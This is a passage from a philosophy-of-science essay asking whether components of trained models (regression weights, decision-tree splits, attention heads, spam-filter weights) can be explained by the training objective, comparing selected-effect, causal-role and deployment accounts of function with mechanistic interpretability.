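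Selected-effect theories exclude the leak by also requiring a history in which variants differed in how well they did and some process kept the successful one because of the effect in question. The leak has no such history, since no process tried out several leaks and kept the poisonous one.

### Choosing a split in a decision tree

A decision tree predicts a number by applying yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether x is below 2.5. Each test, or split, divides the training examples into two groups, and the tree predicts the average target of the group where an example ends up. The standard algorithm calculates the squared error that each available split would leave, keeps the split with the lowest error, and then repeats the process within each group.

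Suppose x takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the targets are 0, 0, 10 and 10. Without a split, the tree predicts 5 for all four, and the squared errors add up to 100.

| Split | Targets below | Targets above | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0, 10, 10 | 66.7 |
| 2.5 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 66.7 |

The split at 2.5 is in the tree literally because it lowers the loss. The algorithm compared it with other candidate splits and kept it because it left less error than they did. Cummins' causal objection doesn't apply, because the algorithm calculated the reduction in error before adding the split to the tree.

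As usual, the explanation needs a contrast. If the targets were 0, 10, 10 and 0, splitting at 1.5 or 3.5 would leave an error of 66.7, and splitting at 2.5 would leave 100. The error would explain why the tree splits at 1.5 rather than 2.5, but not why it splits at 1.5 rather than 3.5, which would depend on how the software breaks ties.

A part can also be indispensable without having been selected for its effect. Suppose a tree has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and an exclusive-or target that is 10 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. With one example of each combination, the error without a split is again 100. Splitting on either input leaves a 0 and a 10 in each group, so the error stays at 100. But if the tree splits on the first input and then splits both groups on the second, the error falls to 0.

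An algorithm that requires an immediate improvement never makes the first split, so the attainment claim fails even though the two-level tree has a much lower loss. An algorithm that splits without an immediate improvement chooses its first split by a tie-breaking rule. That split has a causal role in the finished tree, because the later splits are useless without it, but it has no selected effect, because it had not lowered the error when the algorithm kept it.

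The first split can acquire a function later, during pruning. Many programs grow a large tree and then remove branches that don't reduce the error enough to justify their size. Suppose the program adds a penalty of 10 to the error for each final group. The full tree has four groups and no error, so its total is 40, while a tree with no splits has one group and an error of 100, for a total of 110. The program therefore keeps the first split and the splits below it, this time because of how much they reduce the error together.

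### One set of weights

Least squares involves no such comparison. In the heartbeat example, software can get the second channel's coefficient of −1 by solving two equations. It never tries a coefficient of 0, so it doesn't select among variants. The comparison claim and the attainment claim are still true, so a functional explanation in the sense used so far doesn't require selection. If the coefficient has a strict function, that function more likely comes from the people who chose a solver that minimises the error.

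Gradient descent does take time, but only one set of weights goes through it. If developers used selection instead, they might make three copies of the one-word spam filter, with weights of −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The losses would be 0.79, 0.69 and 0.61, and the developers would keep the third copy. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 also moves the weight from 0 to 0.3, but it uses only the slope at 0 and doesn't first calculate the loss at −0.3 or 0.3. The skull network from Picbreeder, by contrast, did come from a process with variants, because visitors chose among 15 pictures at a time.

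Several authors consider the difference minor. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies beneficial patterns of weights. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be retained, much as traits that enhance fitness are more likely to persist. But gradient descent doesn't retain a configuration just because it reduced the error. For example, a weight of 0.3 produces less error than a weight of 0, but the next step still changes it to 0.53.

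*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* also cites a proof that one model of learning converges to the replicator equation as its steps become very small. In this equation from evolutionary game theory, a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its success exceeds the average. Some learners work like this. For example, a spam filter might combine several fixed rules by giving each a share of the vote. After each email, it multiplies each rule's share by a factor that is larger if the rule did well, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If two rules start with half the vote each and their factors are 1 and 0.5, their shares become two thirds and one third. Ordinary gradient descent, however, doesn't make the weights share a fixed total, and the one-word filter's weight has nothing to compete with.

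### Retention without reproduction

The philosopher Justin Garson's generalised selected-effects theory might cover more kinds of learning. On this theory, an activity is a trait's function if it contributed to the trait's differential reproduction or to its differential retention within a population. For example, a developing brain keeps some synapses and eliminates others, and those that survive can have functions even though synapses do not reproduce.

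Garson still requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Without that condition, a hard rock on a beach would have the function of resisting erosion simply because it outlasts softer rocks. The candidate splits in a decision tree meet the condition, since keeping one means rejecting the others.

The population is harder to find in gradient descent. Every parameter exists from the first step to the last, though its value keeps changing, so the algorithm doesn't keep some parameters and eliminate others. But a pattern, such as a strong connection between a feature and a neuron, can last or disappear.

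Such patterns sometimes do compete. In the networks that ended up storing each feature in a single neuron, one connection grew until the remaining error was too small to keep the penalty from shrinking the competing connections. This looks like differential retention within a population, and on Garson's theory the surviving connection plausibly has the function of storing the feature.

The comparison claim is false as an explanation of why the network stores the feature in this neuron rather than another free one, because either neuron would give the same objective value. The connection survived because it contributed more during training, when competing connections were still weak. A component can therefore have a selected effect without making the finished model better than the alternative would.

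Pruning is a clearer case. Optimal Brain Damage keeps a weight in the network because of its estimated effect on the objective. If that estimate is wrong, the method may have kept the weight for an effect it never had.

Weight decay brings ordinary gradient descent closer to differential retention, because it shrinks any weight that the loss gradient doesn't maintain. With a penalty of 0.1w², the spam filter's weight settles at about 0.68, where the loss raises it by 0.136 per step and the penalty lowers it by the same amount. If the developers then removed every email containing "free" from the training data, the loss would stop raising the weight, and ten more steps would reduce it to about 0.07. Without the penalty, it would stay at 1.39 indefinitely. With weight decay, the weight persists because it continues to lower the loss.

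There are still reasons to doubt that this is selection. Natural selection works on variation that arises without regard to what would be useful, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful direction before changing the weights. Many selected-effect theorists could accept this difference, because they define function by why a trait spread, not by how it arose. But gradient descent also has no separate stage at which one variant does better than another, because it changes the weights and rewards the change in the same step.

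The slope also measures only the effect of very small changes to a weight. A component can persist because every small change would raise the objective, even if the network would do better without it. This limits what the component's function could explain, though natural selection can also get stuck in this way.

The choice of population is a bigger problem. We can group a network's weights by neuron, feature, frequency or layer, and what competed with what may depend on the grouping. Unless the theory specifies which groupings count, someone determined to find selection in a network will usually find a grouping that supports it.

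### Learning as a separate source of functions

Butlin avoids much of this difficulty by following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who treats natural selection and learning from feedback as two ways for a feature to acquire a function. In both, the feature persists, or becomes "stabilised", because of its effects. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can produce outcomes robustly. The gas leak also persists because of its effects, but neither natural selection nor learning produced it.

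Butlin admits that the analogy between learning and selection is imperfect. He says they share five elements: an entity whose features can change, an environment, inputs from it, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist. He adds that learning procedures have functions, because they come from natural selection or from designers, and takes this as a further reason to attribute functions to what they produce.

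Butlin's main example is AlexNet, an image classifier that learned to assign photographs to 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity comes to occur mostly with pictures of pandas. Training tends to preserve weights that make this pattern lead to the answer "panda", because that answer is usually right. On Butlin's account, such stabilised features have functions, and AlexNet as a whole performs the function of classifying images.

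AlexNet doesn't have goals, however, any more than a heart does. Butlin holds that a system has a goal only if it learned to produce its outputs because of their effects over a series of interactions. A program trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games can learn a move that scores nothing now but makes a high score possible later. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training compares each label only with the correct one.

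This distinction depends on how a system was trained. Supervised learning could train a second network to copy the game-playing program's moves exactly. Butlin holds that the copy would still not be an agent, because its training did not take into account what the moves lead to. He says the same of language models trained only to predict the next word, but notes that developers sometimes train them further by reinforcement learning.

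His case for functions without goals is persuasive, but it doesn't settle what function a particular component has. If every panda in the training pictures was eating bamboo, a pattern that responds to bamboo would have lowered the loss as much as one that responds to pandas. It is then unclear whether training stabilised the pattern for detecting pandas, for detecting bamboo or for lowering the loss.

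Philosophers have long had the same problem with frogs and toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things that are usually flies. Goldstein and Levinstein say the toad's perceptual state represents small, dark, moving objects. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) follows Shea in looking for the properties that explain why the behaviour persisted. Frogs survived because they swallowed food, so a frog that catches a black speck with no nutritional value has failed. For the classifier, this test favours pandas over bamboo, because the label "panda" determined whether an answer lowered the loss.

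Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects to applying theories of this kind to language models. These theories became credible by explaining organisms that evolved to feed and flee, and he argues that they lose their explanatory force for systems whose training rewards only adequate language. His objection is mainly to the claim that a model's internal states refer to things in the world. Even if he is right, an attention head could still have the more modest function of helping to predict the next word.

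### Functions from designers and users

Ordinary artefacts such as sundials get their functions from people's intentions. Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) denies that the components of opaque neural networks have functions of this kind. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an unsigned abstract for a 2026 philosophy conference, Hurshman's argument is that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. For example, BERT has an attention head that links verbs to their objects, but nobody put it there believing it would do that.

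According to the abstract, intentions about the whole system are enough to give a component a function. A system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if training only taught it to predict the next word. A component's function is then whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function.

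The abstract's example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but according to the abstract, the minerals had the function of forming them, because the Romans wanted concrete that would last in the sea.

This is a good answer to Hurshman's argument, since people routinely rely on parts they don't understand. The abstract also argues that deployment functions suit researchers who study networks' internals better than history-based functions do. These researchers mostly want to predict failures and make models more useful, so they need to know how a component affects the tasks people use the model for now.

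However, a deployment function usually can't explain why a component is there, because training has normally finished before anyone deploys the model. Two people who download the same weights can also use them for different purposes, which gives the component two deployment functions despite its single training history. Use helps explain the component's presence only if it influences training, or if developers choose which of several trained models to release by trying them on the intended task.

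The account also has a problem with malfunction. According to the abstract, one advantage over Cummins' causal roles is that a component can fail to do what it is supposed to do. But the account says a component has the function of doing something if doing it contributes to the system's purpose. Read strictly, this means a component that doesn't do something can't have the function of doing it, and so can't fail at it. Counting what the component usually contributes would allow for failures on particular occasions, but a component that had never worked would still not count as malfunctioning. Selected-effect theories handle that case more easily, because a heart deformed from birth still belongs to a type that selection favoured for pumping.

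### Three standards for a component

Whether a component is working properly depends on the standard we use to judge it. There are at least three candidates: the loss on the training data, the expected loss on new data, and the purposes of the people who use the model.

Suppose that half of all emails containing the word "Tuesday" are spam, but that eight of the ten in the spam filter's training data are. A word like this has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in eight or more spam emails out of ten, so a filter with weights for thousands of words will pick up many such accidents. If no other word helps to classify these ten emails, training without a penalty gives "Tuesday" a weight of 1.39, the same as "free". The weight is overfitted, meaning that it matches an accident of the training data.

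Suppose also that a user has set the filter to delete any email with a spam probability above 90 per cent. "Free" alone gives an email a probability of 80 per cent, but "free" and "Tuesday" together give it 94 per cent.

| Standard | "Tuesday" weight of 1.39 | "Tuesday" weight of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss on emails with "Tuesday" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Expected loss on new emails with "Tuesday" | 0.92 | 0.69 |
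| A colleague's email saying "I'm free on Tuesday" | Deleted | Kept |

By the first standard, the weight works as well as any weight could. By the second, the filter would be better without the weight. By the third, the weight causes a failure that matters to the user, although a user who deleted only emails scored above 95 per cent wouldn't lose this email.

A selected-effect theorist who thinks the weight's function is to lower the training loss has to say that the weight isn't malfunctioning. One could say instead that its function is to raise the spam probability the model gives to emails that really are spam, since that is how the weight lowered the loss. On that description, the weight fails on the colleague's email, but it also fails on two of the ten training emails, even though no other value would give a lower average loss on those ten. A wrong result on a single email therefore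 isn't enough to make a weight defective.

Developers can make performance on new data part of a model's history by training several filters and keeping the one that does best on a separate set of emails. This selects for performance on emails that gradient descent never used, so a filter full of accidental weights like the one for "Tuesday" is less likely to be kept. But the selection acts on whole filters, so a bad weight can remain in a filter that is otherwise good. If developers only measure the loss on a test set, without using it to choose a filter, the result can't explain any of the weights.

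Users' purposes can also conflict with both kinds of loss. The pneumonia model's negative weight for asthma meets the first standard and probably the second, but fails the third if doctors use the model to decide on treatment.

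## How functional and mechanistic accounts compare

An explanation by the training objective depends on the comparison claim and the attainment claim, whether or not gradient descent counts as selection. A mechanistic account involves different claims about the same component. For each of the six cases, the table lists one question that can be answered with the functional account, one that can be answered with the mechanistic account, and one that requires other information, such as the history of the data or the starting weights.

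| Component | The mechanism explains | The objective explains | Something else explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficient | How an input changes the prediction | Why the coefficient isn't zero | Why the data have that pattern |
| Evenly spaced classes | How the last layer picks a class | Why the classes spread out evenly | Why earlier layers sometimes collapse fully |
| Neuron with several triggers | How later layers tell the triggers apart | Why features share a crowded layer | Why these particular features share |
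| Waves for modular addition | How the network gets a sum right | Why waves replace memorised answers | Why a neuron has frequency 14 and not 15 |
| Grammar-following heads | Which words a head links | Why the model has such heads | Why they fail to form after long suppression |
| Easy and hard features | How the network computes each one | Why it computes both | Why the easy one is stronger |

### Evidence, interventions and errors

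Researchers can trace how a component works from the trained weights and some inputs, but explaining why training produced it also requires the data, the objective and usually the ability to retrain the model. Simon and colleagues point out that anyone who trains a network can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, so the main obstacle is complexity rather than missing information. However, retraining a large model is expensive, so functional claims about language models are often based on a few runs.

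The two accounts also suggest different ways to change a model. Suppose a user wants the spam filter to stop treating "free" as a sign of spam. Someone who knows the mechanism can change the weight from 1.39 to 0, which changes the filter's behaviour at once. But a weight of 1.39 still minimises the loss on the training emails, so if the developers later resume training on them, ten steps of gradient descent bring the weight back to 1.21. Someone who knows why the weight is positive can change the data instead. Adding 60 legitimate emails that contain "free" makes spam exactly half of the emails with that word, and training then takes the weight to 0 and keeps it there.

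Editing a large network requires finding the right component and checking what else it does, because switching off a neuron with several triggers affects the model's response to all of them. Changing the data or a penalty can work without finding the component, but may also alter the rest of the model. Some interventions need both kinds of knowledge. For example, the researchers who suppressed grammar-following heads during training had to know what the heads attend to before they could write a penalty against it.

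Functional accounts most often go wrong by naming a benefit that nobody has measured. In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of this, complaining of "just-so stories" that treat any feature of an organism as an adaptation. Mechanistic accounts can go wrong by giving a part a job it doesn't do. Elber-Dorozko's *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* describes two cautionary examples. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience's standard methods to a microprocessor booting one of three video games, and the methods picked out "Donkey Kong" transistors, although no engineer designs a transistor for one game. Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein built a model of decision-making with no representation of a quantity called action value, but the usual analyses detected one anyway.

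### Is the recipe easier to understand than the result?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that we understand how to train a network far better than we understand the trained network. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students can learn what those lines do. The trained network has millions of weights, and researchers can inspect every one and still be unable to explain how the network distinguishes cats from dogs.

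Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that some skills can't be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and however many rules one writes down, the ones left out still matter. Recognising objects is similar. No general principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them, so a system that knows about balloons has to store these facts. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed networks.

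They also argue, on practical grounds, that someone who knows the architecture, the loss and the learning rule can train variants for other tasks, while someone who has only the trained weights can do little with them except the task the network already performs. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Richards and colleagues in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* for the related idea that network models of vision can serve as explanations because they are compressible.

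This is a good reason to study training, but it shows less about individual components than one might think. We can't tell from a hundred lines of code that training will produce an attention head that links verbs to their objects. We would also need the data, which Lillicrap and Kording agree nobody can summarise, and some account of what training does with them.

Lillicrap and Kording say that a useful description of a trained network would make it possible to write code that builds a capable network directly, without training it. Researchers have attempted this on a small scale. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes work by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI on a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata's team set out to describe the circuit's algorithm in terms people can follow and then rebuild it from scratch in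 a new network. The procedure for modular addition is also short enough to write down. But a curve detector is a small part of one layer, and nobody has written a whole image classifier this way.

### Do hard tasks leave few solutions?

The training recipe would explain more about a model's parts if only a few arrangements of parts could result from it. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that this is sometimes the case. They ask how artificial networks can help explain brains, and they hold that we can understand a system through the constraints that shaped it as well as through its parts. If only a few arrangements can do a task, the need to do the task explains why the system has one of them.

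One example is a one-layer network that Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained in the 1990s. Its objective rewarded accurate transmission of an image and penalized the total amount of activity. The network developed detectors for edges at various angles, much like the cells in V1, an early visual area of the brain, although nobody had built edge detectors into it.

Yamins and colleagues (2014) extended the approach to deeper networks. They trained a network to classify objects in pictures, without using any brain recordings, and then compared it with neurons in monkeys. According to Elber-Dorozko, the network's highest layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the variance in the activity of individual neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area. This was about twice as much as models not optimised for the task. An intermediate layer predicted 51.7 per cent of the variance in V4,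 an intermediate visual area.

Cao and Yamins explain such matches by their contravariance principle, which states that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. For example, far fewer networks could sort photographs into a thousand categories than could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Cao and Yamins therefore advise researchers to begin with a difficult, realistic task instead of a simplified one, and to use networks that are only just large enough for it.

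Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is true by definition, but it doesn't follow that the remaining solutions resemble one another. Finding two numbers whose product is 4 is harder, in their sense, than finding two whose product is positive, yet the solutions to the harder problem include 0.001 and 4,000 as well as 2 and 2. The two skull networks also met the same demanding requirement with very different internals. Researchers have to measure how much the solutions to a task differ, which Cao and Yamins agree is an empirical question.

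Simon and colleagues review measurements showing that networks with different starting weights, widths and architectures often develop similar representations, and that the similarity grows as the networks get larger and perform better. Cao and Yamins would expect this. But a 2026 study found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Simon and colleagues also describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random input. These generators compute almost the same function but may compute it in different ways.

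### From a shared task to a shared mechanism

Elber-Dorozko objects that a system can perform a task without having been shaped for it. A scientist who had never seen a light bulb might notice that it gives off heat and model it as a radiator. The model would be right that the bulb, like a radiator, heats up when connected to electricity. But it would miss how the bulb produces heat, because the bulb was designed to give light. People likewise play chess with abilities that evolved for other purposes, so a program built only for chess is unlikely to work the way they do.

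A task can also be too narrow. A network that learns only to tell zebras from tigers might classify anything black and white as a zebra. People don't rely on that rule, because they also have to tell zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings. Even the object-recognition experiments used pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds, and brains didn't evolve to recognize objects in pictures like that.

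Researchers don't have to guess a trained model's objective from its behaviour, because the developers wrote it down. Elber-Dorozko's warning still applies when researchers use one model to explain another. For example, a small network trained only to add numbers may be a poor guide to how a language model adds, because addition is a tiny part of what the language model learns.

Elber-Dorozko also offers chess as a counterexample to the claim about hard tasks, since chess is difficult and the computer Deep Blue is thought to play it differently from people. The example isn't decisive, because Cao and Yamins compare solutions within a general class of architectures, and Deep Blue wasn't a brain-like network. They could accept the zebra example too, because telling two animals apart is an easy task with many solutions. The light bulb is a more serious problem for them, since a task's difficulty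 doesn't show whether anything optimised the system for it.

Colaço and colleagues take no side on whether networks explain vision, but they stress that predicting neural activity is different from explaining it. A model might have its processing stages in the right order even if what happens at each stage differs from what happens in the brain. They cite a 2022 experiment in which Sexton and Love mapped brain activity onto the layers of a network and checked how well the network then categorised objects. Even activity from early visual areas supported normal performance only when mapped to a late layer. This counts against matching layers to brain areas one by one, as the 2014 results seemed to allow.

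### The case for looking inside

If a shared task is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, researchers have to examine the mechanism itself. Rabiza describes three steps for doing this, which philosophers of science first identified in fields such as biology. Decomposition breaks the system into parts and operations, localisation identifies which part performs which operation, and recomposition combines the results in a working model. Rabiza draws on Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, who argued in 2024 that modern AI systems are so complex that researchers should study them as biologists study organisms, by their functional organisation. "Functional" here refers to causal roles in Cummins' sense.

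In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say the main advantage of mechanistic explanations is that they support interventions, because knowing which parts produce a behaviour shows how to change it. They also warn against looking for the one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real mechanism, and researchers may similarly need one division of a network to control its outputs and another to understand how it generalises.

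Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a stricter definition. An explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level, so it is about the network itself and not about a larger system that uses the network, such as a chatbot that can call other software.
- It is ontic, so it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to idealisations that merely help people to predict it.
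- It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows the process from cause to effect without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show that it is wrong.

They also want explanations to match the network's activity at every layer, not only its outputs. For example, the Clock and Pizza procedures both give correct sums, but explaining a Pizza network by the Clock procedure gets the intermediate steps wrong.

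Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes "telic" explanations, which appeal to a purpose or function, so it excludes explaining a component by the training objective. That is a reasonable way to mark off a field, and they say they don't consider other kinds of interpretability useless.

They suggest that Vikrant Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking is non-ontic because it relies on a hypothetical measure of efficiency. This is less convincing, because the measure is how much weight a circuit needs to produce a given score, which is a real property of the network, and experiments confirmed predictions based on it. A better reason to exclude this work is that it explains why training favours a circuit, not how the circuit operates.

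Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the whole field depends on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network's algorithms. They call this explanatory optimism and offer no arguments for it. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compression are a reason to be cautious about it. Mechanistic methods also make assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, can only find features that are rarely active and correspond to directions, so finding such features doesn't show that the network has no others.

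### Are functional analyses unfinished mechanistic ones?

Some philosophers don't think functional and mechanistic accounts are distinct kinds. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses in psychology are sketches of mechanisms. Such an analysis divides a capacity into simpler tasks but leaves out the structures that perform them. When scientists fill in the structures, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation.

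This argument is persuasive for the kind of analysis that Cummins described. If someone says that a network recognises cats by detecting whiskers and ears and combining the results, the account is incomplete until somebody finds the components that do this. But the argument doesn't apply to explanations by the training objective. A trained spam filter and one whose weight of 1.39 was copied and locked would have the same complete mechanistic description. The low loss explains the weight only in the trained filter, so no further detail about the finished mechanism could supply that explanation.

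### Is a functional explanation short for the history of training?

The two filters differ in their histories, which suggests another reduction. One could in principle calculate every step of training, and so the final weight, from the starting weights, the data and the update rule. Saying that the weight is 1.39 because this value lowers the loss would then be shorthand for those steps.

The objection is right that the explanation depends on history, because the attainment claim is about what training does. But the list of steps includes many details that don't affect the result. Every step raises the filter's weight if it starts at −2 and lowers it if it starts at 4, but the weight ends at 1.39 in both cases. We can see from each list how one run reached that value, but only from the shape of the objective that the weight would have ended up there from either starting point.

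Defenders of optimality explanations in biology can make the same reply, that an explanation that holds across many possible paths contains information that a description of the actual path lacks. How well this reply works depends on the component. Cao and Yamins distinguish cases where every route leads to similar solutions from cases where several solutions were possible and history happened to produce one. In the second kind of case, they say, there is in a certain sense no "why" beyond the accident.

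In modular addition, the model's switch from memorising answers to computing them with waves doesn't depend on the details of a run, but each neuron's frequency does. Grammar-following heads are an intermediate case because they form in ordinary training but not in the usual way after long suppression. The explanation by the objective therefore holds over a range of training paths, and researchers can find its limits by varying the starting weights and the order of training.

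### A physics and a biology of deep learning

Simon and colleagues compare theories of training to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and add a third field, comparable to psychology, that would study a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They expect a mathematical theory of training to emerge, which they call learning mechanics. It would mostly predict averages and other coarse statistics instead of following every weight. They consider mechanistic interpretability still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement, but they expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to explain what a feature means.

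Theorists and interpretability researchers would benefit from each other's work. Theorists could work out when common assumptions in interpretability hold, for example that features correspond to directions, that circuits are confined to particular parts of a network, or that complex computations are built from simpler ones. They could also explain how circuits form during training. Interpretability researchers make discoveries that need explaining. Morwani and colleagues, for instance, proved their theorem about waves after Nanda and colleagues had found the waves in a trained network.

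Simon and colleagues compare the role of such a theory to that of evolution in biology, and borrow Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Cao and Yamins adapt the same remark but replace evolution with optimisation. The two versions differ because a theory of training can also explain a component by its starting weights or by the order of learning, even if the component gives no advantage. Functional explanations would be only the part of learning mechanics that explains components by how they lower the objective.

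The theory could also change what counts as an advantage. Suppose two valleys of J are equally deep, with curvatures of 0.5 and 3. With a step size of 1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 minus the curvature. The distance halves at every step in the broad valley but doubles in the narrow one, where the weight jumps from side to side until it leaves. J has the same value at the bottom of both valleys, so that value can't explain why training ends in the broad one.

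Simon and colleagues report that theorists can now describe gradient descent on the full dataset as descent in very small steps with an extra penalty on curvature. With that penalty included, a broad valley in the loss is better than a narrow one of the same depth. If researchers found similar hidden penalties for other optimisers, some components that now look like accidents might turn out to have an advantage that isn't written into the training objective. Simon and colleagues list this as unfinished work for the optimisers developers normally use, and they leave open whether networks generally minimise some measure of complexity.

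They anticipate the objection that theorists have tried for decades without success, and reply that deep learning's practical success is recent and has given researchers many new phenomena to explain. They also anticipate the objection that solvable models are far simpler than language models, and reply that theories of small pieces are already useful. For example, developers can choose a step size on a small model and keep it for a much larger one. This is a real achievement, but it concerns training settings and doesn't explain any component of a language model.

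Lillicrap and Kording questioned comparisons with physics in 2019. Temperature and pressure can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They were criticising the search for compact models of what a brain computes, and a theory of learning is closer to what they recommended. But their point still limits theories of averages, because a law about the typical attention head won't explain why one head links verbs to their objects. Explaining that would also require a theory of the text the model learned from, and Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems.
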